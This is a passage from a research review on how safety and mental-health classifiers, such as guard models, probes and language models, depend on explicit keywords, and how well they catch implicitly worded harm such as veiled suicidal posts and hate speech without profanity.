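| Aegis-Defensive | 76 (30.4%) | 89.0% |

A false alarm rate of 4% is low, but WildGuard, an older model, did better. Both guards were trained on WildGuard's training data, which may have prepared them for XSTest's harmless questions with violent verbs. Two of the three safe training prompts that Tasawong and colleagues quote are questions of this kind, about crushing the competition and conquering a level in a video game.

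LR-GUARD's low rate of flagging harmless prompts on XSTest did not hold on every dataset. The same version of the guard flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 6% in WildGuard's test set, but 40% in AEGIS2.0, a dataset from NVIDIA. Some of the AEGIS2.0 flags may reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful. When Islam and colleagues trained the guard on AEGIS2.0 instead, the rate there fell to 16%.

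### Probes on a model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that receives the numbers a language model computes while reading a text, rather than the text itself. Probes are attractive guards because a chatbot computes these numbers anyway. If the numbers represent meaning, a probe might depend less on particular words.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the internal states of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, using harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary prompts from another. The probes correctly classified at least 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets, but wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

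In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in prompts with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a weapon into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to the way harmful prompts are typically phrased as well as to trigger words.

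A masking test would probably not expose the probes' reliance on phrasing. They flag a question about bread because of how it is phrased, and similar phrasing would still trigger them with the harmful words masked, so they would keep much of their recall.

Three of the same models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, with an accuracy of at least 96.5% on each of four datasets. But those datasets are easy to tell apart, so the high accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also exceeded 95% on most of the combinations of familiar data that Wang, Wei and colleagues tried. They did not publish the models' direct answers on XSTest, which would have been a harder test.

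More recent evidence suggests that probes can capture more than words, though it does not concern harm. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the outside world. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request already contains the number needed to answer it.

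| Method | Main test, all three answers right | Misleading wording, all three right |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Classifiers based on words or sentence embeddings | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |

The probes lost 30 to 34 points when the wording was misleading, while the baselines lost 45 to 50. So the internal states contained useful information that the baselines could not extract from the text, but the wording still misled the probes on many requests.

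The training data may explain the difference from the harm study. Choo and colleagues built half of their training set from scenarios that each contained one request of every type, so a request's topic did not reveal its label. Wang, Wei and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from separate datasets, so a probe could succeed by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Their result may therefore reflect poorly matched data rather than a limit on what internal states contain. Training a harm probe on closely matched pairs, then testing it on XSTest, would help settle this.

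### Why few false alarms do not prove good recall

A guard can avoid false alarms simply by flagging very little. On XSTest, Llama Guard 3 had fewer false alarms than LR-GUARD, but it missed 46 of the 200 harmful prompts, while LR-GUARD missed 9. Llama Guard 3 was similarly accurate on harmless profanity in HateCheck but did not stand out on hateful sentences after masking.

High recall on XSTest does not solve the problem either, because most of its harmful prompts are open requests for something dangerous. A guard that flagged only prompts with a violent verb aimed at a person would let through questions about killing a computer process and flag questions about killing a neighbour, so it would do well on both the safe and the harmful prompts in this kind of test. But it would miss every threat that contained no violent verb, because it would use context only to decide whether an alarming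 word was innocent.

ARBITER and LR-GUARD may have a similar tendency. They must quote the exact words that make each flagged prompt unsafe, and Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER's verdicts depend on the words it quotes. Quoting makes the verdicts easier to check, but it suits explicit harm better than harm that emerges only from the prompt as a whole. On WildGuard's test set, which includes prompts that disguise their purpose, the version of LR-GUARD that did so well on XSTest missed 13% of the harmful prompts. Some of the missed prompts may have been explicitly harmful, and Islam and colleagues do not report recall separately for prompts without explicit cues.

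In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of error in their own small guard. It raised false alarms on figures of speech and on fragments such as "Like a gun?", and it missed harmful requests that were worded indirectly and had no explicit keywords. Some of the apparent mistakes came from doubtful labels. One benchmark, for instance, labels a question about how to "wipe out the competition" as unsafe, so a guard that correctly ignores the violent verb is marked wrong.

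*Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a similar pair of failures in guards that write down the user's intent before giving a verdict. After ordinary fine-tuning, a guard often described a harmless intent correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of its wording. When a harmful prompt was disguised, the guard tended to repeat the innocent framing instead of identifying the real goal. Correcting the first failure would reduce false alarms on XSTest but would not fix the second, and measuring the second requires harmful texts that contain no alarming words.

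## Do classifiers catch harm that was never put in explicit words?

Classifiers usually catch less implicit harm than explicit harm, but the gap varies widely by model and test. On single sentences, three language models' recall was 3 to 27 points lower for implicit harm. On a set of implicit suicidal posts, recall ranged from 52% to almost 100%, but the set had no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. No study appears to have set out to test whether losses under masking predict these results, but figures in one hate speech study allow a rough comparison and suggest a link.

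Ordinary datasets are a poor source of implicit examples, partly because some definitions exclude them. Hasan and Saquer had two people check a sample of their Reddit posts and instructed them to label a post suicidal only if it contained an overt intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan. A post that only hinted at suicidal thoughts did not qualify. Researchers who want such posts have to look for them separately or create them.

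### Suicidal posts that avoid saying so

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,308 implicit suicidal posts. They based the writing instructions on two psychological frameworks. The first is the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people connect words about themselves with words about life or death. People with suicidal tendencies tend to connect themselves more strongly with death and less strongly with life, so one instruction was to write a narrator who feels distant from life's joys. The second describes automatic negative thoughts, such as treating a single failure as proof that everything will fail.

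For each post, a program picked two or three of the associations at random. For many posts it also picked one of 12 situations, such as unemployment or bereavement, and sometimes one or two negative thought patterns. Other posts started from real Reddit posts that psychiatrists had labelled as suicidal ideation. The language model then had to convey a wish to disappear without directly mentioning death. Two annotators read the posts, and Li and colleagues kept only those that both thought expressed suicidal ideation.

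This check supports the labels, but it also removed any post that was too subtle for one of the annotators, and those posts would probably have been the hardest test. Some of the remaining posts still contain explicit cues, such as the word "death" in one of the published examples.

Li and colleagues gave the posts to eight models of the time, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and collected their replies rather than asking for labels. They then told GPT-4 that the writer was suicidal and had it judge whether each reply was suitable. GPT-4 judged 86% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies suitable, 36% of Llama 3.1 70B's, and 40% to 64% of the other six models'. Li and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to detect implicit suicidal ideation.

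A model could recognise the danger and still give an unsuitable reply, because a suitable reply had to meet several conditions, including encouraging the writer to seek help from real people. When Li and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight models, although harmful replies (those scoring below 60 out of 100) became rarer for seven. If the models had mainly been missing the danger, the warning should have led to more suitable replies. But the warning mentioned "existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning" and not suicide, so it may have steered the models towards a conversation about philosophy.

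In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with or without labels describing the risk. The labels made the models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. Clinicians' instructions on how to respond did reliably make them safer. Recognising a risk and responding well to it therefore seem to be separate abilities.

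Scores for replies are a poor substitute for recall, because even experts disagree about what a good reply is. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 indirect messages about self-harm and distress and built automated judges that imitate individual practitioners. The same replies from GPT 5.6 Terra fully met one simulated peer supporter's standards 64.8% of the time and another's 90.5%.

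### Can a classifier score well by flagging everything?

In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) did ask for labels on Li and colleagues' posts. Their system saves money by using large models only for unclear cases. A small BERT encoder, trained on Reddit posts from a suicide forum and a forum for teenagers, classifies every post first. The system accepts the encoder's label if the post is short and the encoder's confidence is high, as was the case for 68% of the Reddit test posts. The remaining posts go to a second stage.

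Song and colleagues built two versions of this second stage. In the voting version, a language model judges the post under three prompts (ultra-sensitive, conservative and balanced), and the encoder breaks ties. In the other version, a language model only fills in a form about the post, with entries such as the level of distress and any hint of a farewell. Simpler classifiers then use the form to produce probabilities, which the system combines with the encoder's.

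The table compares both versions with single models. The false alarm rates can be calculated from the published recall and F1 because half of the Reddit test posts are harmless.

| Classifier | Recall, Reddit | F1, Reddit | False alarms, Reddit | Recall, implicit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT encoder alone | 96.7% | 97.4% | 2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 84.8% | 85.4% | 14% | 51.7% |
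| GPT-5, ultra-sensitive prompt | 100.0% | 71.0% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced prompt | 90.5% | 91.9% | 6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, ultra-sensitive prompt | 99.7% | 78.6% | 54% | 97.9% |
| Two-stage system, form version | 98.1% | 98.0% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Two-stage system, voting version | 98.7% | 97.6% | 4% | 99.9% |

The implicit set has 1,605 posts in this study, all of them suicidal. With no harmless posts, precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall r:

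F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

The F1 of 99.7% that Song and colleagues report for implicit posts therefore gives no information beyond the recall. High recall can also be uninformative here, because a model can achieve it by flagging most posts. Under the ultra-sensitive prompt, GPT-5 caught 99% of the implicit posts but also flagged 82% of the harmless Reddit posts.

The two-stage systems had much lower false-alarm rates, wrongly flagging only 2% to 4% of the harmless Reddit posts, but the encoder settled most of those posts at the first stage, whereas every implicit post went to the second. The published scores for each stage imply that the second stage wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless posts that reached it in the form version and about 22% in the voting version. Those posts came from the teenagers' forum. The fairest comparison would use sad posts that resemble the implicit ones but express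 no suicidal thoughts, and the rate might be higher still on those.

Sending every implicit post to the second stage also left the routing untested. On its own, the encoder missed about 185 of the 1,605 posts. Under normal routing, the complete system would have accepted any of those mistakes that the encoder made confidently on a shorter post. The encoder may also have missed posts because of their length rather than their indirect wording. Its limit was 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the implicit posts averaged 420, compared with 168 for the Reddit posts.

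### Coded terms in SuiChat-CN

Wang and colleagues divided 2,923 conversations from SuiChat-CN by whether literal or indirect terms were more common, then compared the few-shot accuracy of 22 models on the two groups. The messages are real, but even the implicit chats contain coded terms from the word list, and a model may have learned what those mean.

| Class | Mostly literal terms | Mostly indirect terms |
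|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| Depression | 70.1% | 54.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| Method or plan | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Attempt | 57.6% | 44.5% |
| Incitement or abuse | 54.2% | 68.4% |
| All classes pooled | 68.3% | 66.9% |

The 1.4-point difference between the pooled figures was not significant (p = 0.12). Pooling combines correct answers from all classes, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. With indirect terms, the models were 13 points worse at recognising attempts and 16 points worse at recognising depression, but 13 points better on irrelevant chats and 14 points better on incitement. The remaining difference depends on the mix of classes in each group. If every class counts equally, the indirect group scores about a third of a point higher. A platform that looked only at the pooled score would conclude that wording hardly matters, even though its classifier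 would recognise far fewer attempts when people used coded terms.

Two of the gaps fit keyword dependence well, since literal terms helped the models recognise real attempts and misled them in harmless chats. The gap for incitement is harder to explain, but the models may sometimes have mistaken an insult that mentioned death for a sign of the speaker's own suicidal thoughts. Wang and colleagues found all four large gaps significant, but their tests overstate the certainty by treating different models' answers to the same conversation as independent.

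Wang and colleagues found that 37.6% of high-risk samples contained implicit (coded) signal words but no explicit ones, so a filter for explicit words would miss all of these samples. The true share is probably lower, because they used a subset of 442 signal words for this count, with 390 of the full list's 1,366 implicit entries but only 52 of its 2,142 explicit ones. Some samples counted as purely implicit may contain explicit words that are only in the full list.

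### Sentences, long inputs and videos

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested the same three models on explicit and implicit harm, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences. The table gives recall on single sentences, with explicit harm before the slash and implicit harm after it.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
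|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 95.9% / 87.7% | 88.5% / 68.6% | 97.7% / 88.6% |
| Offensive language | 94.0% / 80.6% | 86.6% / 59.1% | 90.5% / 72.4% |
| Toxic comments | 99.5% / 96.6% | 98.2% / 87.9% | 98.8% / 95.1% |

Recall was lower for implicit harm than for explicit harm in all nine comparisons. Qwen 2.5 had the largest gaps but also the fewest false alarms. Based on its scores for offensive language, it wrongly flagged an estimated 31% of the harmless sentences, compared with 58% for Llama 3. Llama 3's higher recall on implicit harm may therefore be partly due to its flagging more sentences overall, whether harmful or not.

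Ghorbanpour and Fraser then mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists, mostly of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and asked the models which sentences were harmful. The models found fewer harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew, and generally did worse when the harmful ones were near the end. In lists of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful, all three models again did better on explicit harm than on implicit harm. This comparison used only one length, so it doesn't show whether long inputs make implicit harm especially easy to miss. Random lists also lack the surrounding conversation that often reveals implicit harm.

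*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services also struggled with implicit hate speech, particularly when a text did not refer to the targeted group by a familiar name.

The harmful message in a short video may not be in its words. For *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 videos from platforms including Douyin, X and Instagram. Their implicit category covers videos that normalise harmful values, such as one in which the text, sound and pictures together present pregnancy as a reason to avoid responsibility. Three annotators labelled each video independently, and their agreement was high even for this category (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

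Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text, put only 27 (16%) of the test set's 172 implicit videos in the right category. Li, Yu and colleagues then added descriptions of the speaker's emotions and the background sounds, and had the model choose a rough category before making a detailed check. This raised the number to 73 (42%), while false alarms for the implicit category rose only from 16 to 19. F1 for that category was still just 55%, compared with 79% to 81% for the other three harmful categories (discrimination, misinformation, and violent or sexual content).

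The 42% recall figure counts a video as missed even if the model put it in another harmful category, so the model may have classified more than 42% of the videos as harmful. The implicit category also covers a different subject from the others, so its low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of judging values, not just the lack of explicit cues.

### Does masking predict recall on implicit harm?

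Masking removes explicit words from a text, but an author who used such words may also have described the danger openly in other ways, and those descriptions remain. A writer who only hints at the danger may leave much less for a classifier to detect. A classifier could therefore do well on masked texts and badly on texts that were implicit from the start. The reverse is also possible if masking damages the text.

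Boulila and colleagues came close to testing this by scoring one classifier on masked posts and on posts that had never named a condition. But a post can describe a condition openly without naming it, and results for one classifier cannot show whether classifiers that lose more performance under masking also miss more implicit harm. *MATCHA* (2026), a study of Chinese social media posts about mental disorders, found that masking reduced performance about twice as much on texts with many explicit cues as on texts with few. We would expect this difference simply because masking removes less from texts with few cues, and it doesn't show which models would do worst on implicit cases.

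The best available comparison comes from Ye and colleagues' study of profanity, which tested the same six systems under masking and on hateful texts without profanity. The systems that lost the least recall under masking generally had the highest recall on the texts without profanity. Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 were the top two on both measures, and Llama 3.1 and Perspective API were the bottom two. The rank correlation is 0.89 (p = 0.03). Without Perspective API it is 0.80, which could be chance with only five systems (p = 0.13). The two sets of texts were also in different languages, and hate without profanity can still be explicit.

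In SuiChat-CN, masking the signal words lowered GPT-5's recall by 1.8 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.7, so neither model seemed to depend much on them. But when Song and colleagues gave both models the balanced prompt, GPT-4o mini caught 94% of the implicit posts and GPT-5 only 52%. The two studies used different languages, tasks and prompts, and the prompt clearly matters, since the ultra-sensitive one raised GPT-5's recall to 99%.

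A proper test would run many models with the same prompt on masked texts, naturally implicit texts and harmless texts on the same subjects. Without the harmless texts, the models most inclined to flag any text would score highest on both kinds of harmful text, and the two scores would correlate even if masking did not measure how well a model recognises implicit harm.

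## Why do some models keep their recall when others lose it?

No single property of a model explains why masking lowers recall for some models and not for others. Step-by-step reasoning makes some models flag more texts and others flag fewer. Neither size nor safety training has a consistent effect. DeepSeek-R1, which Wang and colleagues highlight as robust in SuiChat-CN, may have been stable partly because it never answered some segments.

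### Small losses without robustness

A model that gives every text the same label loses no recall under masking, even though it has learned nothing. Stable recall is therefore meaningful only if the model's recall was high before masking and it raised few false alarms.

A low starting score also limits how far recall can fall. Mistral-7B's recall rose from 36.8% to 38.0% with the words masked, but it missed most cases both times. Subtracting the 16.7% expected from chance with six classes makes the losses easier to compare. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B lost similar amounts, 6.5 and 8.7 points, but DeepSeek-V3 kept 89% of its above-chance recall while Llama3-8B kept only 48%.

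### How unanswered texts can hide a loss

Language models sometimes refuse to label a text, or reply in a form that the software can't read. If researchers drop these cases instead of counting them as errors, a model can seem robust because it stopped answering the hard texts. For example, if masking made a model leave 40 of 100 harmful texts unanswered, dropping them would mean measuring recall on only the other 60.

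| | As written | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts answered | 100 | 60 |
| Harmful texts caught | 76 | 48 |
| Recall on answered texts | 76% | 80% |
| Recall on all texts | 76% | 48% |

The opposite can happen if alarming words make a model refuse. Suppose it answers 40 texts as written and catches 34, then answers 90 masked texts and catches 63. Its recall on answered texts falls from 85% to 70%, although it catches nearly twice as many. This is plausible for hate speech. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine models asked to rewrite hateful posts politely. Refusals were most common on the dataset with the most names of social groups, and a mask might remove those names.

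When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as an annotator, it gave a valid label for only 35% of the conversations. DeepSeek-V3 gave one for 54%, and a 32B model distilled from R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's written answers) gave one for 100%.

The few-shot recall scores in SuiChat-CN also appear to leave out unanswered segments. Wang and colleagues say their accuracy scores for each class count only answers their software could parse. For 21 models, they published both these scores and the overall recall. The average of the six class scores matches the overall recall to within rounding for 20 of the models, including R1, and to within 0.3 points for the other. R1's unanswered segments therefore can't have counted as misses.

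R1's scores may be based on very few answers. When a test has equal classes and a model answers every segment, its overall accuracy equals its average recall across the classes. R1's overall accuracy was 74.8% and its average recall was 76.0%, which suggests it left some segments unanswered. Its six class scores also all match fractions with denominators below 20, such as 10/13 and 16/19. Only about one in eight percentages in that range would match such a fraction by chance, and no other model's six scores all do. If R1 answered 150 segments, the standard error of its recall would be about 3.5 points, so its rise from 76.0% to 77.6% would be uninformative.

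None of this shows that selective answering caused the rise. Wang and colleagues did not publish the share of valid answers in the masked test, so the number of segments R1 answered may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

It is also unclear why the answers are missing. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1 declines to answer when it is unsure. R1 doesn't fail this often in general; only 2.9% of its output was invalid on the unrelated tasks in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026). It may have refused because of the subject, or reached its output limit before giving a label. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), overlong output was the main cause of failure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, which also appear in the SuiChat-CN results.

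Responses cut off by a length limit are easy to mistake for refusals. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* first described its invalid responses as mostly genuine refusals, but withdrew that description after finding that 98% of them had ended exactly at the length limit.

If refusals are the cause, the unanswered segments are unlikely to be a random sample. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* found that chatbots accessed through APIs directly answered nearly all low-risk questions about suicide but only 25% of very-high-risk ones. Refusal rates also differ by model. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while most other models almost always engaged. Both studies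 examined replies to users, so refusal may be rarer when a model only has to choose a label.

Dropping a few answers usually matters little. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification, Mistral 7B gave unreadable answers for 7% of the documents, and leaving these out raised its accuracy by about three points. With 65% missing, the uncertainty is much greater. If a model answers a share *a* of the harmful texts and has recall *r* on those, its recall on all of them could be anywhere in this range:

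a × r ≤ recall on all harmful texts ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

If a model answers 35% of the texts with a recall of 76%, its recall on all the texts could be anywhere from 27% to 92%, depending on how it would have classified the rest. A masking test should therefore report the share of valid answers with and without masking, and compare recall on the texts that the model answered both times.

### Related models with different reasoning training

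A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This training might reduce keyword dependence, because the model can infer what the rest of a conversation implies before it labels it. SuiChat-CN includes several pairs of closely related models that differ in their reasoning training. The table shows how masking changed each model's recall, in points.

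| Comparison model | Change | Related model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | +1.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −9.1 | QwenLong-L1-32B | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | −4.2 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | −2.5 | Ring-flash-2.0 | −9.9 |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model and taught R1 to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The gap between them is weaker evidence that reasoning helps a model keep its recall, because they did not both answer every segment. Ring-flash-2.0 lost four times as much recall as Ling-flash-2.0, its non-reasoning counterpart. The distilled version of Qwen3-8B also did worse than Qwen3-8B, which can itself reason step by step.

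The 32B pair is the most informative, because both models answered every conversation when they served as annotators. QwenLong-L1-32B started as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (*LoongRL*, 2025) and was trained further with reinforcement learning on questions about long documents (*QwenLong-L1*, 2025). Masking lowered its recall by 7.5 points less than it lowered the original model's. On 1,200 segments, a gap of more than about 3.6 points between two models' changes would be unusual by chance, assuming a standard error of 1.3 points for each. The extra training probably made a difference, but it added both reinforcement learning and practice with long texts, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

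Distillation may not pass on everything the original model learned. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) describes how the distilled models learned from 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek's help, without reinforcement learning of their own. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that distillation and reinforcement learning taught models different things about mathematics. But in that study, a model given distillation-style training and then reinforcement learning resembled the distilled models, so the finding doesn't explain why QwenLong-L1 did so much better than its predecessor.

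Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation mainly weakens the ability to use evidence that arrives late in a conversation. R1 led its 32B distillate by 5 points when both were given the first 30% of each conversation, and by 9 when they were given all of it. The masking results fit this explanation less well. The distillate lost 4.4 points without the surrounding messages and 9.1 with the words masked, so it seems to have depended more on the words than on the context.

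### The same model with and without reasoning

Switching reasoning on and off in one model is a better test, because the model's size and training stay the same. Ye and colleagues did this with four models in their profanity study. On masked hateful sentences, reasoning reduced the loss of recall for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it for Qwen 3 14B. On harmless sentences with added swear words, reasoning reduced false alarms for the two larger models and increased them for the two 8B models.

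Figures from REACT, a multilingual dataset, suggest a reason. The table gives average accuracy without reasoning before the slash and with reasoning after it. None of the prompts included examples.

| Model | Hateful, profane | Hateful, not profane | Harmless, profane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% / 89% | 57% / 69% | 92% / 83% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% / 85% | 64% / 65% | 88% / 78% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 90% / 87% | 74% / 68% | 77% / 79% |
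| Gemma 3 12B | 96% / 73% | 77% / 53% | 83% / 89% |

With reasoning, the 8B models flagged more of all three kinds of text, so they caught more hate but raised more false alarms. The larger models did the opposite. The gap in recall between hate with and without profanity narrowed only for Llama 3.1, and with reasoning it was 19 or 20 points for all four models. Reasoning mostly changed how readily these models flagged a text, and did little to help them recognise hate without profanity.

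The prompt may have contributed to this. It had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful, which directed their attention to the words that Ye and colleagues suspected were misleading them. A prompt that started with the target and the writer's attitude might have had a different effect.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran a similar comparison on safety classification without masking any words. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Reasoning raised its average accuracy from about 77% to 81%. But at a threshold that allowed it to wrongly flag at most 1% of safe texts, reasoning lowered its recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning also lowered average recall at that threshold for the five general-purpose models tested without further training and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

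The cause was overconfidence. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one example, the "unsafe" score for a safe text rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote out its reasons. A stricter threshold can't remove such a false alarm without also discarding many correct flags.

Extreme scores could also make a model look robust to masking. Suppose two models use a threshold of 0.5, and hiding a word lowers each model's score for a harmful text by 0.09. A model that scored the text 0.55 now scores it 0.46 and misses it, while a model that scored it 0.99 now scores it 0.90 and still flags it. Both models depended on the word equally. Researchers could check for this by comparing scores as well as verdicts, or by setting each model's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms.

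### Are larger models less dependent on keywords?

Model size explains little of the variation in recall loss in SuiChat-CN. Among the 29 models whose size Wang and colleagues list, larger models tended to lose slightly less recall, but the rank correlation is only 0.26 and could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Llama-3.3-70B lost less than Llama3-8B (1.1 points versus 8.7), but in the Qwen3 family the 8B model gained 1.9 points while the 32B model lost 2.6 and the 235B model lost 0.3.

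Models of the same size can also differ widely. Of two 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, one lost 21.5 points and the other, which Google had trained to follow instructions, lost 2.5. If the first was the plain pretrained version, as its name suggests, its drop may have come more from trouble following the labelling instructions than from a poor understanding of suicide risk.

Ye and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to added profanity, because Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 14B raised more new false alarms than the 8B models did. The two Qwen models are the only ones from the same family. The 14B model was more easily misled by an added swear word, but it lost less recall than the 8B model when the profanity in hateful sentences was hidden.

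An older study, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), also found that larger models were more likely to exploit shortcuts, in that case shortcuts in the examples in a prompt. Such trends may not continue at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined 11 tasks on which performance had seemed to worsen as models grew, and on six of them performance improved again in sufficiently large models. Ye and colleagues' results cover only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

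### Training on safety data

Ye and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 3's robustness to its safety training. Meta built it from Llama 3.1 8B, so the general version of that model makes a good comparison. Llama Guard 3 lost less recall than the general version when the researchers masked profanity, but more when they replaced it with a tag. Its accuracy on harmless sentences also fell further when they added swear words, although it was still the highest.

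On REACT, the two models had almost the same recall on both kinds of hate, but Llama Guard 3 was 15 points less accurate on harmless profanity. The comparison gives no consistent sign that safety training reduced the dependence on profanity. It is imperfect because Llama Guard 3 uses its own categories of harm, some of which may cover texts that the hate labels do not.

Training on safety data can make false alarms more common. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 400 million parameters on about 29,000 labelled prompts. On new prompts from the same source, these models were more accurate than an 8-billion-parameter language model that worked only from instructions. But they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%.

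The models in that comparison differ in both size and training, so either could explain the gap. Harmful prompts were also more common in the training data than in the test data, which may have made the small models flag too many prompts. Alderete and colleagues did control some factors in how a model learns the task. With one training method, having the model write a sentence of explanation after its verdict raised accuracy by 4 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length did not raise it. The explanation could not affect the verdict it followed, so it must have helped during training. Alderete and colleagues did not mask any words, so we don't know whether the explanations also reduced keyword dependence.

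### Does a long conversation make up for a missing word?

If several parts of a text point to the same danger, a model can still classify the text correctly when one of them is masked. SuiChat-CN segments average about 19 messages, while HateCheck sentences are short and often contain only one clue. Masking raised Qwen 3 8B's recall by 1.9 points in the SuiChat-CN group chats, but in the profanity study it lowered the model's recall more than it did for most other models. These results fit the explanation, but the two tests also differ in language and task, and masking a slur may have made some HateCheck sentences harmless.

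In SuiChat-CN, the models that lost more recall without the surrounding messages also tended to lose more when words were masked (a rank correlation of 0.41). If context made up for the masked words, the models that used context most should have lost the least from masking. Part of the correlation is an artefact, because both losses are measured from the same few-shot score. If that score happens to be too high, both losses look too large.

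A direct test needs a condition that Wang and colleagues did not run, in which the model sees only the isolated message, with its signal words masked. The benefit of context would then be:

compensation from context = recall lost by masking the isolated message − recall lost by masking the same words in the full conversation

A positive result would mean that the other messages make up for some of the missing words. Some isolated messages would have almost nothing left after masking, so people would need to check which ones still showed a risk. Adding the surrounding messages back a few at a time would also help. Separately varying the number of messages and the share that point to danger, as Ghorbanpour and Fraser did with their lists of sentences, could show whether a model needs more evidence of danger or just more text.

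## Can training or correction reduce keyword dependence?

Several methods reduce keyword dependence, but they often make the classifier miss more harm or raise more false alarms. Methods that teach a classifier to judge a word by its context work best. Removing the word's influence altogether works less well, because explicit cues are often real evidence of harm.

### Fine-tuning on group chats

Wang and colleagues took seven of the models they had tested on SuiChat-CN and fine-tuned them on labelled group chats. The table shows each model's few-shot F1 with the signal words present (before the slash) and masked (after the slash).

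| Model | Before training | Gap | After training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 / 33.2 | 23.1 | 83.2 / 85.1 | −1.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.5 / 18.5 | 14.0 | 79.2 / 80.1 | −0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 65.7 / 58.9 | 6.8 | 80.5 / 73.9 | 6.6 |
| Phi-4 | 61.6 / 55.5 | 6.1 | 81.7 / 79.1 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 62.1 / 59.6 | 2.5 | 64.1 / 64.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 / 60.4 | 2.1 | 84.2 / 81.6 | 2.6 |
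| GLM4-Z1-9B | 65.8 / 65.5 | 0.3 | 86.9 / 82.0 | 4.9 |

The average gap fell from 7.8 points to 1.9 after training, but nearly all of the drop came from Gemma-2-9B and Llama3-8B. The average gap for the other five models was 3.6 points before training and 3.3 after. GLM4-Z1-9B had almost no gap before training and a clear one after.

Gemma-2-9B and Llama3-8B were also the weakest models before training. Llama3-8B's masked F1 of 18.5% was barely above chance. Its original gap may have come as much from trouble following the instructions as from reliance on the signal words, and fine-tuning taught it the task.

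The models' use of context changed more consistently. Before training, five of the seven did worse with the signal words masked than with the surrounding messages removed. After training, all seven did worse with the messages removed, and the average loss from removing them had grown from 3.7 points to 6.1. The trained models therefore seem to have used the surrounding messages more.

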